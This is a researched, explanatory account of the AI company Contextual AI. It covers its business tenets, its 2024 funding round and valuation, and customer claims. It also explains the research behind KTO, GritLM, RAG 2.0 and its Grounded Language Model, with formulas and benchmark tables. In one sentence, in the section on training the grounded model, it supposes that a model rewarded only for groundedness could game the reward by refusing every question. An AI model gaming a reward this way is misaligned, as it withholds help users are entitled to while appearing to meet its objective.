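By August 2024 Contextual AI had condensed its pitch into two tenets. The first was "systems over models". The company argued that a language model is a small part of what a business needs, and that a system whose parts are optimized together will easily beat a badly designed one, even one with an excellent model. Vu was slightly more cautious, using "often" instead of "easily".

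Some independent evidence supports this. Leung and colleagues cut their RAG system's wrong answers by more than a third without changing the language model. But most of the remaining errors came from the generator, so a better model would probably have mattered more after that. The tenet also compares a good system with a bad one, so it doesn't cover a customer who puts a leading general model into a well-designed system. That combination was probably the competition Contextual AI had most reason to worry about.

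The second tenet was "specialization over AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most tasks. Contextual AI described AGI as fundamentally a goal for consumer products, because the maker of a consumer assistant cannot know what the next user will ask. A business knows what it wants from a system in a given use, so the developer can tune every part for that purpose. The company also argued that its approach reduced costs. Kiela told Wolfberg that its system was roughly ten times better than competing products in accuracy and performance for a given number of parameters. As Wolfberg explains it, a model with 70 billion parameters could run on infrastructure built for 7 billion without losing accuracy. The article gives no test results for either claim.

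One objection to specialized models is that general models keep improving. A company may spend months tuning a small model for chip manuals, only for the next general model to do the job better without any tuning. Singh's own field is an example. In 2019 he and his colleagues doubted that a single network would learn to read text in photographs without a specialized component. By 2026, the best general model came within five points of the best specialized parser on *ParseBench-2*, a test of document parsing. A lead that small, on a test designed by the parser's own maker, may not justify a separate supplier for every customer.

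This objection is weaker against the first tenet. However good a general model becomes, it can't answer from a private service bulletin until some system finds the bulletin and supplies it. A better model can also replace the old one in such a system. Wolfberg reported that Contextual AI's platform worked with different open models, including Mistral's and Meta's Llama, and could accommodate a customer's preference. But replacing the model means repeating at least some of the tuning, which weakens the case for tuning it heavily.

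Kiela later moved toward the first tenet. "The model is almost commoditized at this point," he told VentureBeat at the launch of a later product, and he said the bottleneck was access to a company's own documents and knowledge. If models are nearly interchangeable, a supplier has to earn its money from the rest of the system. That is consistent with selling specialized retrieval and tuning to a customer's documents, but harder to reconcile with the 2023 argument that businesses needed a different kind of language model.

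### The Series A of August 2024

On August 1, 2024, Contextual AI announced an $80 million Series A, the round that usually follows the seed. This brought the total from its two announced rounds to $100 million. Greycroft led the round. The other returning investors were Bain Capital Ventures, Lightspeed, Lip-Bu Tan, Sarah Guo's firm Conviction, and Recall Capital. Marcie Vu, a partner at Greycroft, joined the board. The company said she had played an important part in the stock market listings of Google and Facebook.

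The four new investors were Bezos Expeditions, which invests for Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and the venture arms of Nvidia, Snowflake and HSBC. The last three had business as well as financial reasons to invest. Contextual AI developed its retrievers on Nvidia chips, which it rented through Google Cloud. Snowflake, which stores and processes data for other companies, said that after the investment its customers would be able to install Contextual AI's software directly in their Snowflake accounts. Snowflake already sold its own tools for building RAG systems, and presented Contextual AI as an option for customers who wanted a complete package. HSBC, the London-based bank, intended to use Contextual AI's product.

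Contextual AI had about 50 employees at the time and told Wolfberg that it planned to double that by the end of the year. Most worked in Mountain View, with some in New York and London. The company said it would use the money to expand its operations and speed up sales. It advertised that businesses could build applications on its platform "in minutes", but SiliconANGLE's *Contextual AI nabs $80M for its ‘RAG 2.0’ platform* (2024) noted that the platform was not yet generally available, and the company had not announced a launch date.

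### The $609 million estimate

Contextual AI did not disclose its valuation. PitchBook, which sells data on private businesses, estimated it at $609 million post-money, which includes the $80 million invested in the round. By that estimate, the company was worth $529 million before the investment. If all of the money went into new shares, the investors in the round received 80/609, or about 13%, of the company.

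A private company's post-money valuation is roughly the price per share that investors agree to, multiplied by the total number of shares. Outsiders often don't know either number, so PitchBook uses corporate and regulatory filings when they contain enough information, and says its results are generally within 5% to 10% of the true figure. Otherwise, it may estimate a valuation from the news. For example, if PitchBook learns from a press release that an investor paid $10 million for 10% of a company, it records a valuation of $100 million and marks it as estimated.

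The $609 million could have come from either method. If it came from filings, the valuation the investors agreed on was probably between about $548 million and $670 million. A figure pieced together from news reports could be further off. PitchBook does not consider a guess from similar companies good enough. PitchBook's *How accurate are estimated private company valuations?* describes an older test in which its data scientists tried to predict valuations from the size of the round, earlier rounds, the industry, the investors and the location. Their best model came within 15% of the actual valuation for only about 40% of companies.

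Even an exact post-money valuation can differ from what a buyer would pay, because it treats all shares as equally valuable. Investors in a late round often get better terms than founders and employees, such as the right to get their money back first if the company is sold. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev used the terms in legal filings to value 135 American startups with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations were on average 48% higher than their estimates of fair value, and 13 were more than double. Contextual AI was smaller and younger than the companies in that sample, so the 48% may not apply to it, but the $609 million is more likely to be too high than too low.

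### What Qualcomm and HSBC had agreed to

When it announced the round, Contextual AI also named two large companies, whose commitments were quite different. The chip designer Qualcomm had signed a multi-year contract. Its customer engineers have to search tens of thousands of documents to help device makers with technical problems. Qualcomm had built prototypes of a search-and-answer tool, but their accuracy stopped improving at a level too low for daily use. Contextual AI said its platform raised accuracy enough for Qualcomm to go ahead with deployment.

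The announcement included no accuracy figures and said that use by engineers around the world was still to come, although Vu and SiliconANGLE both wrote that Qualcomm already "uses" the technology. Qualcomm does seem to have put it into use later. In a Contextual AI case study published after the announcement, a Qualcomm director of engineering operations said her company had "achieved exceptional accuracy at scale", but the quotation includes no figure.

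Vu also wrote that Contextual AI had improved accuracy by up to four times over a baseline, but she did not identify the customer or the baseline. If accuracy means the share of questions answered correctly, a fourfold gain is possible only from a baseline of 25% or less. A gain over such a low baseline is little help in judging how Contextual AI would have compared with a competent rival.

In its announcement, the company said HSBC "plans to leverage" its technology to find and summarize market outlooks, financial news and internal documents, for investment research and for guidance on the bank's own procedures. The company did not mention a signed contract. Vu again made a stronger claim, writing in the present tense that HSBC "leverages" Contextual AI for its retail and private banking managers.

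HSBC was also an investor, and its *Ventures* page lists Contextual AI in its portfolio. The bank says these investments support its own digital transformation, so it is normal for it to back a supplier, but its stake makes its praise weaker evidence about the product. Ian Glasner, the HSBC executive quoted in the announcement, was in charge of ventures as well as emerging technology, while Qualcomm's statement came from the vice president of the department that was going to use the software.

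It is unclear how far HSBC's plan with Contextual AI went. In September 2025 HSBC Private Bank announced a tool that summarizes the bank's research reports and outside news from more than 10,000 sources (*HSBC deploys Wealth Intelligence for its wealth management staff*, 2025). HSBC's own developers built it on an OpenAI language model. Its purpose is very close to part of what the bank had planned with Contextual AI. Lavanya Chari, a senior HSBC executive, told Joe Pickard of *Private Banker International* that month that the tool had been in development for over a year, so work on it began at about the time of the Series A or earlier. In 2025 HSBC also announced a multi-year partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer of general models, which HSBC said would give it access to Mistral's commercial models, including future ones.

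For at least one of the uses it had discussed with Contextual AI, HSBC chose to combine a general model with a system built by its own staff. This does not prove that HSBC dropped Contextual AI, which continued to list the bank as a customer, because a bank of that size can easily run several such tools at once.

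## Training research, 2023 to 2024: KTO, GRIT and RAG 2.0

Contextual AI published research from its first year, while it was still building its product. Two papers from February 2024 are directly relevant to RAG. KTO trains a language model using simple approval or disapproval of its answers, and GRIT trains one model to act as both retriever and generator. That spring the company announced RAG 2.0, its name for training the retriever and generator together as one system. KTO and GRIT have full papers and public code, but the evidence for RAG 2.0 comes mainly from the announcement.

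The company's first paper, *Towards Language Models That Can See* (Berrios, Mittal and colleagues, 2023), presented LENS, a system in which ready-made vision programs describe a picture in words and an unmodified language model answers questions from the description, with no joint training. LENS scored 62.6 on a standard test of questions about photographs, compared with 56.3 for the largest version of DeepMind's Flamingo and 65.0 for the best version of BLIP-2, both of which needed extra training on images and text.

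### KTO: learning from single judgments

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example answers. The last stage, alignment, uses people's judgments of answers. In the older alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and its scores guide the language model's training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, drops the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers.

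Pairs take a lot of work to collect because someone has to read two answers to the same question and choose. The technician in the pump example sees only one answer, and might click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A business can collect thousands of these clicks from an assistant already in use. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) described Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that can learn from them. Ethayarajh did the work as an intern at Contextual AI, and Kiela was last author.

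DPO and KTO start from the same quantity. Write x for a question and y for an answer. The model in training gives the answer a probability π(y|x), and a frozen copy of the model from before this stage gives it π_ref(y|x). The implied reward is

r(x,y) = ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

This is positive if training has made the answer more likely. DPO compares the rewards of a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂:

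DPO loss = −ln σ(β × [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)])

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula needs the difference between two rewards, so it can't use a question with only one answer. KTO compares each reward with a baseline, z₀, instead:

value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β × [r(x,y) − z₀])

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β × [z₀ − r(x,y)])

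KTO loss = average over all examples of (λ − value)

The other symbols are as follows:

- **z₀** is the average reward over all the answers the model in training might write. Statisticians call this the KL divergence between the model and its frozen copy, and it measures how far training has moved the model overall.
- **β** sets how quickly the value levels off as the reward moves away from the baseline. The usual setting is 0.1.
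- **λ_D and λ_U** are the weights of desirable and undesirable answers, both 1 by default. The λ in the last formula is whichever of the two applies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frozen copy answers the technician's question with "60 Nm" 10% of the time, "45 Nm" 40% of the time and something else 50% of the time. Partway through training, the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. If all other answers count as one, the rewards and the baseline are

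r(60 Nm) = ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.39

r(45 Nm) = ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.69

r(other) = ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.22

z₀ = 0.40 × 1.39 + 0.20 × (−0.69) + 0.40 × (−0.22) = 0.33

With β at 0.5 and both weights at 1, a thumbs-up on "60 Nm" has a value of σ(0.5 × [1.39 − 0.33]) = 0.63 and a loss of 0.37. A thumbs-down on "45 Nm" has a value of σ(0.5 × [0.33 + 0.69]) = 0.62 and a loss of 0.38. Both losses were 0.50 at the start of training, when all the rewards and the baseline were 0. Each click gives training a loss to reduce, even if nobody rated the other answer.

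The baseline, z₀, discourages any change that makes a good answer more likely but also shifts the probabilities of many other answers, because z₀ would rise too and cancel the gain. Computing z₀ exactly would mean generating many answers during training, which is slow, so KTO estimates it. It matches each question in a small batch with the answer to a different question, averages the rewards for these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledged that this estimate is biased, but when they removed the baseline, scores fell by 4.0 points on a test of math word problems and by 3.6 on a set of reasoning tasks.

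KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. In their experiments with gambles, the median person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. KTO takes from this theory a reference point and a curve that flattens in both directions, but its default weights treat gains and losses equally. On most benchmarks, KTO worked best when the good examples had the same total weight as the bad ones or up to 1.5 times as much, so people's stronger response to losses was a poor guide to the settings.

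The weights can also compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. With 100 good answers and 1,000 bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues would leave the weight on bad answers, λ_U, at 1 and set the weight on good answers, λ_D, between 10 and 15.

### KTO against DPO

The main experiment used seven models from two families. Both methods used the same pairs of answers, but for KTO the team labeled the preferred answer in each pair good and the other bad. GPT-4 then judged whether each trained model's answers were better than the answers that supervised fine-tuning would have used as examples. The table compares the two methods on models that had not first gone through supervised fine-tuning.

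| Model family | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion | No significant difference |
| Llama | 7 billion | KTO significantly better |
| Llama | 13 billion | KTO better, but not significantly |
| Llama | 30 billion | KTO significantly better |

After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every model size. KTO's clearest advantage was therefore that the larger Llama models could skip that stage. Without it, models trained with DPO tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation. The team used DPO's usual learning rate (the size of each training step) for both methods. KTO generally works best with a rate two to ten times higher, so the setup probably didn't favor it.

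In a separate test with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, people preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, and the DPO model's in 62.1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were closer, at 65.2% and 60.0%. The human judges agreed with GPT-4 on only about two thirds of comparisons, which is a reason for caution about the main experiment, where GPT-4 was the only judge.

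Because all of this data began as pairs, KTO might have benefited from them indirectly. To check, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per question for the Mistral model. This removed 72% of the training data, but the model still did slightly better than the DPO version, at 63.1% by GPT-4's judgment. On the smallest Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the good answers. These results are the most relevant for a business, because its users rarely rate two answers to the same question.

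Gains varied widely by task. On the Zephyr model, KTO scored 53.5 on the math word problems, compared with 40.0 for DPO. But KTO scored 31.2, compared with 36.5 for DPO, on TyDi QA, a multilingual test in which the model answers from a supplied passage. This test is probably the closest in the paper to what the generator does in a RAG system. KTO's lower score may partly reflect style, because answers lose points for words that are not in a short reference answer.

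### Where KTO falls short

KTO learns most from answers whose rewards are near the baseline. The size of the update from an example is proportional to σ(t) × (1 − σ(t)), where t is β times the distance from the baseline. This is 0.25 when t is 0 but about 0.007 when t is −5. A mistaken thumbs-up on a terrible answer may have little effect, which is useful, but so may a correct answer that is hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expected DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs, and suggested a lower β and longer training where KTO learns too little.

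They expected KTO to do better than DPO when people disagree. They proved that DPO's ideal result can favor the minority's answer if the starting model favored it strongly enough. If raters split 60–40 and β is 0.1, the starting model must favor the minority's answer by about 58 to 1. With a 51–49 split, 1.5 to 1 is enough, so the problem mainly affects close calls. KTO's update moves toward the majority's answer by default, which the team noted is not fair by every standard.

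Whether an answer should be labeled "good" also depends on the model being trained. An answer that would improve a weak model may be worse than what a strong one already writes, and KTO would then push the strong model toward it. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, another paper from Contextual AI, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) addressed this with two versions of a loss for pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One makes the preferred answer more likely, and the other makes both answers less likely but reduces the rejected one's likelihood more. They also had GPT-4-turbo make small corrections to the model's own answers, so that each pair differed mostly in quality. After training on 32,000 such pairs, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 7.65 points on a hard benchmark, which closed 45% of its gap to GPT-4-turbo.

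Their experiments included a paired version of KTO and one dataset in which weaker models had written about 80% of the preferred answers. The best KTO-style model trained on that dataset lost 1.00 point on one edition of the benchmark but gained 4.05 on another. The model trained with the second version of the new loss gained 2.70 and 4.80 on the same two editions. These results weakly support the worry about strong models.

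Researchers have continued to use KTO, but it has not become the standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, lists it among methods that add to the options without making RLHF obsolete. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO's single-answer labels to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to models that don't write text strictly from left to right. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) describes KTO as suitable when bad answers are noisy, sparse or incompletely paired. Hugging Face used the anchored method to align its small open model SmolLM3, according to the model card, *SmolLM3 3B*.

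The most serious challenge to KTO came partly from its own authors. KTO as published is an offline method, so it learns from a fixed set of answers. Online methods generate new answers from the model throughout training and rate them. In *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training on a test of following instructions, with both KTO and DPO. Regularly updating the frozen copy and limiting how much any single token could affect training closed the gap, even with offline data. Liu and colleagues cautioned that this works only if the answers are good and the starting model already assigns them a fairly high probability. An assistant's own recent answers, logged with users' clicks, would probably meet the second condition.

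### GRIT: one model that embeds and generates

*Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (Muennighoff, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes GritLM, a single model trained both to produce embeddings and to write answers, which normally takes two models. Contextual AI, the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft collaborated on the work, and Singh and Kiela were the paper's last two authors.

Instructions and special markers determine whether GritLM embeds text or generates it. When it embeds a text, each token can draw on the tokens before and after it, and the model averages its final internal state over the whole text to get the embedding. When it generates text, each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in an ordinary language model.

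Training adds up two losses:

L = λ_Rep × L_Rep + λ_Gen × L_Gen

L_Gen is the standard loss for language models, the average of −ln p over the tokens of the example answers, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. L_Rep is for embeddings. For each question q in a batch, with its matching passage d, it is

−ln [exp(τ × sim(q,d)) / (sum of exp(τ × sim(q,d′)) over all passages d′ in the batch)]

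Here sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. The loss is small when the question's embedding is much closer to its own passage than to the other passages in the batch. A larger batch gives each question more wrong passages for comparison, so the team used batches of 2,048 for embedding and only 256 for generation. The two λs weight the embedding and generation losses. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the embedding loss more weight at first, because the model could already generate text but had never learned to produce embeddings.

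The researchers built GritLM from Mistral's open models and compared it with versions trained only for embedding or only for generation. Embedding scores are averages over 56 datasets, and generation scores are averages over six tests.

| Model | Embedding | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, trained only to generate | 41.2 | 55.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, trained only to embed | 66.8 | 7.6 |
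| GritLM 7B | 66.8 | 55.5 |
| GritLM 8x7B | 65.7 | 65.7 |

GritLM 7B had the best embedding score of any open model at the time, and doing both jobs did not reduce its performance. The larger version embedded slightly less well, probably because the team had limited computing power and had to use a much smaller batch. However, making embeddings with a model of this size takes a lot of computing power and storage. BGE Large, with 335 million parameters, scored 64.2, and its embeddings take up a quarter of the space.

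The team also ran KTO on the finished models. This raised their scores for open-ended answers by more than ten points and barely changed their embeddings. On TyDi QA, the larger model's score fell from 58.2 to 31.4, while the smaller one's hardly changed. A developer combining GRIT and KTO to get answers from supplied passages would have had to check for a similar drop.

### Reusing computation on long documents

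When a language model processes a passage, it computes intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which later tokens use. A normal RAG system computes an embedding for each passage in advance but stores only the embedding and the text, so the generator has to process the retrieved text from the beginning when a question comes in. Because GritLM is both retriever and generator, it can save the keys and values while it makes the embedding and load them when the passage is needed.

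Muennighoff and colleagues measured this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the 2020 RAG paper also used, with 2.7 million documents. The times are for a 4,000-token document, a one-token question and a 16-token answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Time on a CPU | Time on a GPU | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 21.0% | 4.3 s | 0.24 s | None |
| Ordinary RAG | 30.5% | 14.2 s | 0.39 s | 43 GB |
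| Saved documents | 33.4% | 5.3 s | 0.27 s | 30 TB |
| Saved documents and question | 18.4% | 5.2 s | 0.26 s | 30 TB |

Saving the documents cut the time by 63% on an ordinary processor (CPU) and by 31% on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) designed for AI. The speed-up of more than 60% for long documents in the paper's summary is the CPU figure. A company that runs its models on GPUs should expect a reduction of about a third. The team found the gain negligible with only 250 tokens to reuse, so the method mainly helps with long documents.

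Reusing the documents' computation also takes about 700 times as much storage. The saved results can stay on disk, but the system must load about 12.5 megabytes for each document it uses. The slight gain in accuracy may be specific to this test. Reusing the question's computation instead helps when the question is long. It took 54% less time on a CPU for a question of 4,000 tokens, but accuracy fell from 30.5% to 25.5%. Reusing both lowered accuracy to about the level of no retrieval at all, because the model had processed each text without the other.

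An ordinary generator could get the same saving from stored documents by processing them all in advance and keeping the results, but this would take an extra pass over the whole collection. GritLM already has to make that pass to produce its embeddings.

The team trained GritLM to embed and to generate on separate examples. They didn't train it on the full task of finding a passage and answering from it, but suggested that as a next step. Since both jobs use the same parameters, they thought the ordinary next-token loss might be enough to penalize both retrieving irrelevant passages and making poor use of relevant ones.

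### What RAG 2.0 trains

The idea behind RAG 2.0 was to train all the components of a RAG system together on the full task. Contextual AI's *Introducing RAG 2.0* proposed pretraining, fine-tuning and aligning them as a single system, "backpropagating through both the language model and the retriever". The company called the resulting models Contextual Language Models (CLMs). It called the typical RAG system of the time a "Frankenstein's monster" of off-the-shelf parts, which worked individually but had not been trained together or on the customer's field.

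Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network. The training program measures how wrong an answer is, then works backward through the calculation to find how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. If a developer trains only the language model, the model can learn to make better use of the passages it gets, but the retriever keeps returning the same ones. If the developer also backpropagates through the retriever, a wrong answer about the pump can change which passages the system finds next time.

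This is difficult because a search either returns a passage or leaves it out. A tiny change in a passage's score usually doesn't change the results, so the error stays the same and the program can't determine which way to adjust the scores. The 2020 paper avoided this by weighting the answers from each passage by the retriever's probabilities, which do respond to small changes. Contextual AI did not say which method it used.

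In its announcement, Contextual AI contrasted RAG 2.0 with RAG built from frozen models. RAG was commonly built that way in 2024, but in the 2020 design Kiela's team had already trained the part of the retriever that embeds questions together with the generator. RAG 2.0 differed from the 2020 model mainly by extending joint training beyond fine-tuning to pretraining and alignment, and by covering "all components", which, if taken literally, includes the part of the retriever that embeds passages.

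Training that half takes a lot of computation because each update makes the stored embeddings outdated, as the 2020 team had noted. Only embedding the whole collection again fully fixes this. *REALM* (2020) describes a compromise in which training continued with a slightly outdated index while a second job rebuilt it in the background every several hundred steps. REALM did this only in pretraining. Meta's Atlas, from 2022, refreshed its index every 1,000 steps, according to *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023). The same paper warns that REALM's approach quickly becomes impractical for collections of trillions of tokens.

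Suppose a system trains for 10,000 steps, with 64 questions per step and 10 passages per question. The training itself uses 6.4 million passages. If the index holds 21 million passages, as in 2020, and the system rebuilds it every 500 steps, the rebuilding takes 20 × 21 million = 420 million embeddings, more than 65 times as many. A single company with 100,000 passages would need far fewer. Contextual AI did not say whether it rebuilt its indexes during training or froze the part of the retriever that embeds passages.

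The company trained the CLMs on Google Cloud's H100 machines, about two years before the licensing agreement with Google DeepMind.

### The 2024 benchmarks

Contextual AI reported that CLMs beat frozen RAG systems built on GPT-4 or on the best open models, such as Mistral's Mixtral, in all of these tests:

| Test | Task | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and TriviaQA | Factual questions | The answer must match the reference exactly |
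| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts from several articles | Exact match, with only one search allowed |
| HaluEvalQA and TruthfulQA | Faithfulness to evidence and avoidance of false claims | No comparison with GPT-4 |
| FreshQA | Facts that change quickly | Retrieval from a web search index |
| FinanceBench | Questions about companies' financial documents | A stand-in for confidential customer data |

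The company said the gains on customers' own data were even larger, but outsiders can't check those results because the data is private. It also reported improvements in law and hardware engineering similar to those on FinanceBench.

Contextual AI strengthened the comparison by testing two kinds of frozen system and reporting both results. The basic one received no examples. For the other, staff chose the chunks carefully, wrote the prompts by hand and included worked examples, which made it harder to beat.

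But the stronger systems were still frozen, so the tests can't separate the effect of training the parts together from the effect of training them at all. A model fine-tuned on questions like those in Natural Questions would probably do well on that benchmark even if its retriever had been trained separately. Contextual AI did not disclose the models' training data, size or architecture. It does not seem to have published a later paper on the CLMs, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment as they could with KTO and GRIT.

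Exact match scoring on three of the datasets may also have helped the CLMs, because it counts a correct answer inside a longer sentence as wrong. When Muennighoff and colleagues checked 20 answers that GritLM gave without retrieval, they found that exact match had marked four correct ones as wrong, so they chose a more lenient measure. A CLM trained to give short answers would not lose points this way. GPT-4 might, although the worked examples in its prompt should have reduced the problem.

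The comparison of faithfulness, the quality that mattered most to Contextual AI's customers, did not include GPT-4. The two tests require the probabilities that a model assigns to given answers, which the company could not get from GPT-4.

Contextual AI also compared CLMs with long-context models, which can read very long texts. It built collections of biographies ranging from 2,000 to 2 million tokens and asked more than 100 questions about the people in them. It reported that RAG 2.0 was more accurate and used much less computation. However, it tested only one long-context model, GPT-4-Turbo, and only up to 32,000 tokens. Beyond that, it compared RAG 2.0 only with frozen RAG. The test showed that a CLM could still find facts among 2 million tokens, but not that it was better than a model that could read them all at once. Questions about a single named person are also unusually well suited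 to search. The debate over whether long-context models make retrieval unnecessary continued after 2024.

### Joint training before and after RAG 2.0

Researchers outside the company had already shown that training both the retriever and the language model could work well. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reported more than 42% accuracy on Natural Questions after training on only 64 examples, 3 points better than a model with 50 times as many parameters. Patrick Lewis, one of its two lead authors, was also the first author of the 2020 RAG paper. *RA-DIT* (2023) describes a lighter method that trains an existing language model to use retrieved passages and ignore distracting ones, and tunes the retriever toward passages that help the model answer. It was competitive with Atlas without the extensive pretraining.

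Researchers have since treated passing a training signal through the search step as an open problem. In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the 2020 approach gives a biased signal because it ignores every passage outside the top few, while a common alternative gives a very noisy one. They proposed a different way of sampling passages. In *CLaRa*, a project led by Apple researchers, He, Bai and colleagues (2025) selected passages in the ordinary way when answering, but used a smooth approximation of that selection when passing the training signal backward. Five years after the 2020 paper, they still froze the document representations to avoid rebuilding the index during training.

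The RAG 2.0 announcement did not compare training the two parts together with training them separately. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025), from the bank Capital One, made that comparison using four combinations of small open models and two sets of questions. Joint training followed the RAG-Token formula from 2020. The table gives the percentage of exact matches and the training time, averaged over the four combinations.

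| Training | HotpotQA | Time | PopQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | – | 12.6 | – |
| Retriever only | 11.1 | 3.5 h | 18.2 | 0.4 h |
| Generator only | 28.4 | 23.8 h | 32.1 | 2.9 h |
| Both, separately | 29.3 | 27.4 h | 40.6 | 3.2 h |
| Both, together | 29.5 | 49.3 h | 41.6 | 8.0 h |

Training made a very large difference, which supports Contextual AI's case against frozen systems. Training the parts together added at most one point over training them separately and took about twice as long or more. If the same was true of the CLMs, most of their lead over frozen systems came from specialization rather than joint training. The CLMs may have been different, since Lawton and colleagues tested a simple system without a reranker, only fine-tuned existing models, made one pass through the data and left the passage embeddings frozen.

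In that study, as in 2020, joint training had the practical advantage of needing no marked passages, while training the retriever separately did need them. It also found the right passages slightly more often. A company such as Qualcomm might have years of answered support questions but no record of which page each answer came from. For that company, not having to mark the pages could matter more than the extra point of accuracy.

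## The Grounded Language Model and LMUnit: keeping answers to the sources

A generator may answer from memory even when it has the right passage, and Contextual AI found that general models often did this in its customers' systems. According to the company's *Introducing the most grounded language model in the world*, these models relied on their training over the supplied text, did not follow instructions to keep to the sources, or lost track of the material in long exchanges. The company gave no figures for how often this happened.

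Contextual AI built the Grounded Language Model (GLM) to keep answers to the sources. The GLM was part of the company's platform by January 2025, and from March developers could also use it separately, with their own retriever.

### How the GLM treats its sources

In an example from Contextual AI's documentation, the first request supplies four passages on emperor penguins, and the GLM describes the species from them. The second asks for a comparison with the Adélie penguin but supplies only passages about Adélies. The GLM lists facts about Adélies, then writes that the documentation provided has no specific information about emperor penguins. It doesn't use its own earlier description, which is still in the conversation, or what Llama, the model underneath, almost certainly learned about emperor penguins in training. Once the request includes both sets of passages, the GLM writes the full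 comparison. This strictness means that a developer has to send the relevant passages again with every question.

The GLM was also meant to keep the conditions a source attaches to a fact. Kiela told VentureBeat that if a document says a formula holds only in most cases, most models repeat the formula as if it were always true, while the GLM includes the qualification. He described the model as "a bit more boring" than a standard one.

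Contextual AI said the GLM writes citations into its answers as it generates them. The sample answers in the documentation for the standalone version have no citations, so it is unclear whether developers got them by default.

The switch for leaving out commentary, avoid_commentary, is off by default. Contextual AI defines commentary as conversational text that contains no verifiable claims but may make an answer more helpful. In the penguin answer, for example, the GLM introduced one list by calling the birds' breeding habits "particularly fascinating".

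The line between commentary and fact is not always clear. In a sample answer about solar power in Africa, the GLM wrote that installations had reached 10.4 gigawatts, "supported by" an 80% fall in the cost of solar modules. The source lists both facts but does not connect them.

### The base model and its training

Contextual AI built the GLM on Meta's open Llama models. According to Google Cloud's customer page about the company, the team had thought it might need to build its own model, but Llama let it concentrate on mid-training and post-training instead. Mid-training usually means further training on selected text after general pretraining. Post-training covers fine-tuning and alignment.

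Accounts of the base model differ. Google Cloud names Llama 3.1 70B. Singh's January 2025 post for Contextual AI, *Benchmarking Contextual RAG Agents*, names Llama 3.3, and the March announcement gives only "Meta Llama 3". Meta released Llama 3.3 only in a 70-billion-parameter size, the same as Llama 3.1 70B, so the GLM's size is fairly certain. Google Cloud and Singh could both be correct, because the documentation lists two versions of the GLM without naming the base model of either.

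Google Cloud's page also mentions LMUnit and a Groundedness Reward Model, two models that Contextual AI built on Llama to judge answers. A reward model's scores can guide another model's training, as in RLHF. William Berrios, a researcher at the company, said the team used its work on the other models for the GLM's reinforcement learning, but he did not make clear whether those models supplied the rewards directly. Rewarding groundedness alone would not be enough, because a model could earn the reward by refusing every question. In its announcements, the company does not explain how it balanced groundedness against helpfulness or what data it used.

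### The 88% score on FACTS Grounding

In March 2025 Contextual AI reported that the GLM scored 88% on the FACTS Grounding benchmark, ahead of models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind had launched the benchmark in December 2024 with Google Research, Google Cloud and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests written by people. Each comes with source text of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from it. The requests cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, but the team excluded any that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. The test involves no search, so it measures only the generator.

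Three language models judge each answer in two stages:

1. **Does it address the request?** One example of a failure is an answer to a question about why revenue fell that mentions only "challenges". An answer is out only if all three judges reject it.
2. **Is every claim grounded?** Each judge fails an answer if a single claim lacks support in the source text.

The final score is the percentage of answers that pass, averaged over the three judges. The GLM's 88% covers only the public half of the requests, while the scores VentureBeat gave for Claude and GPT-4o match the paper's averages over both halves. Averaging the paper's results for the public half gives a fairer comparison.

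| Model | Score in VentureBeat | Public half only |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.6% | 82.9% (experimental version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 78.8% | 78.2% |

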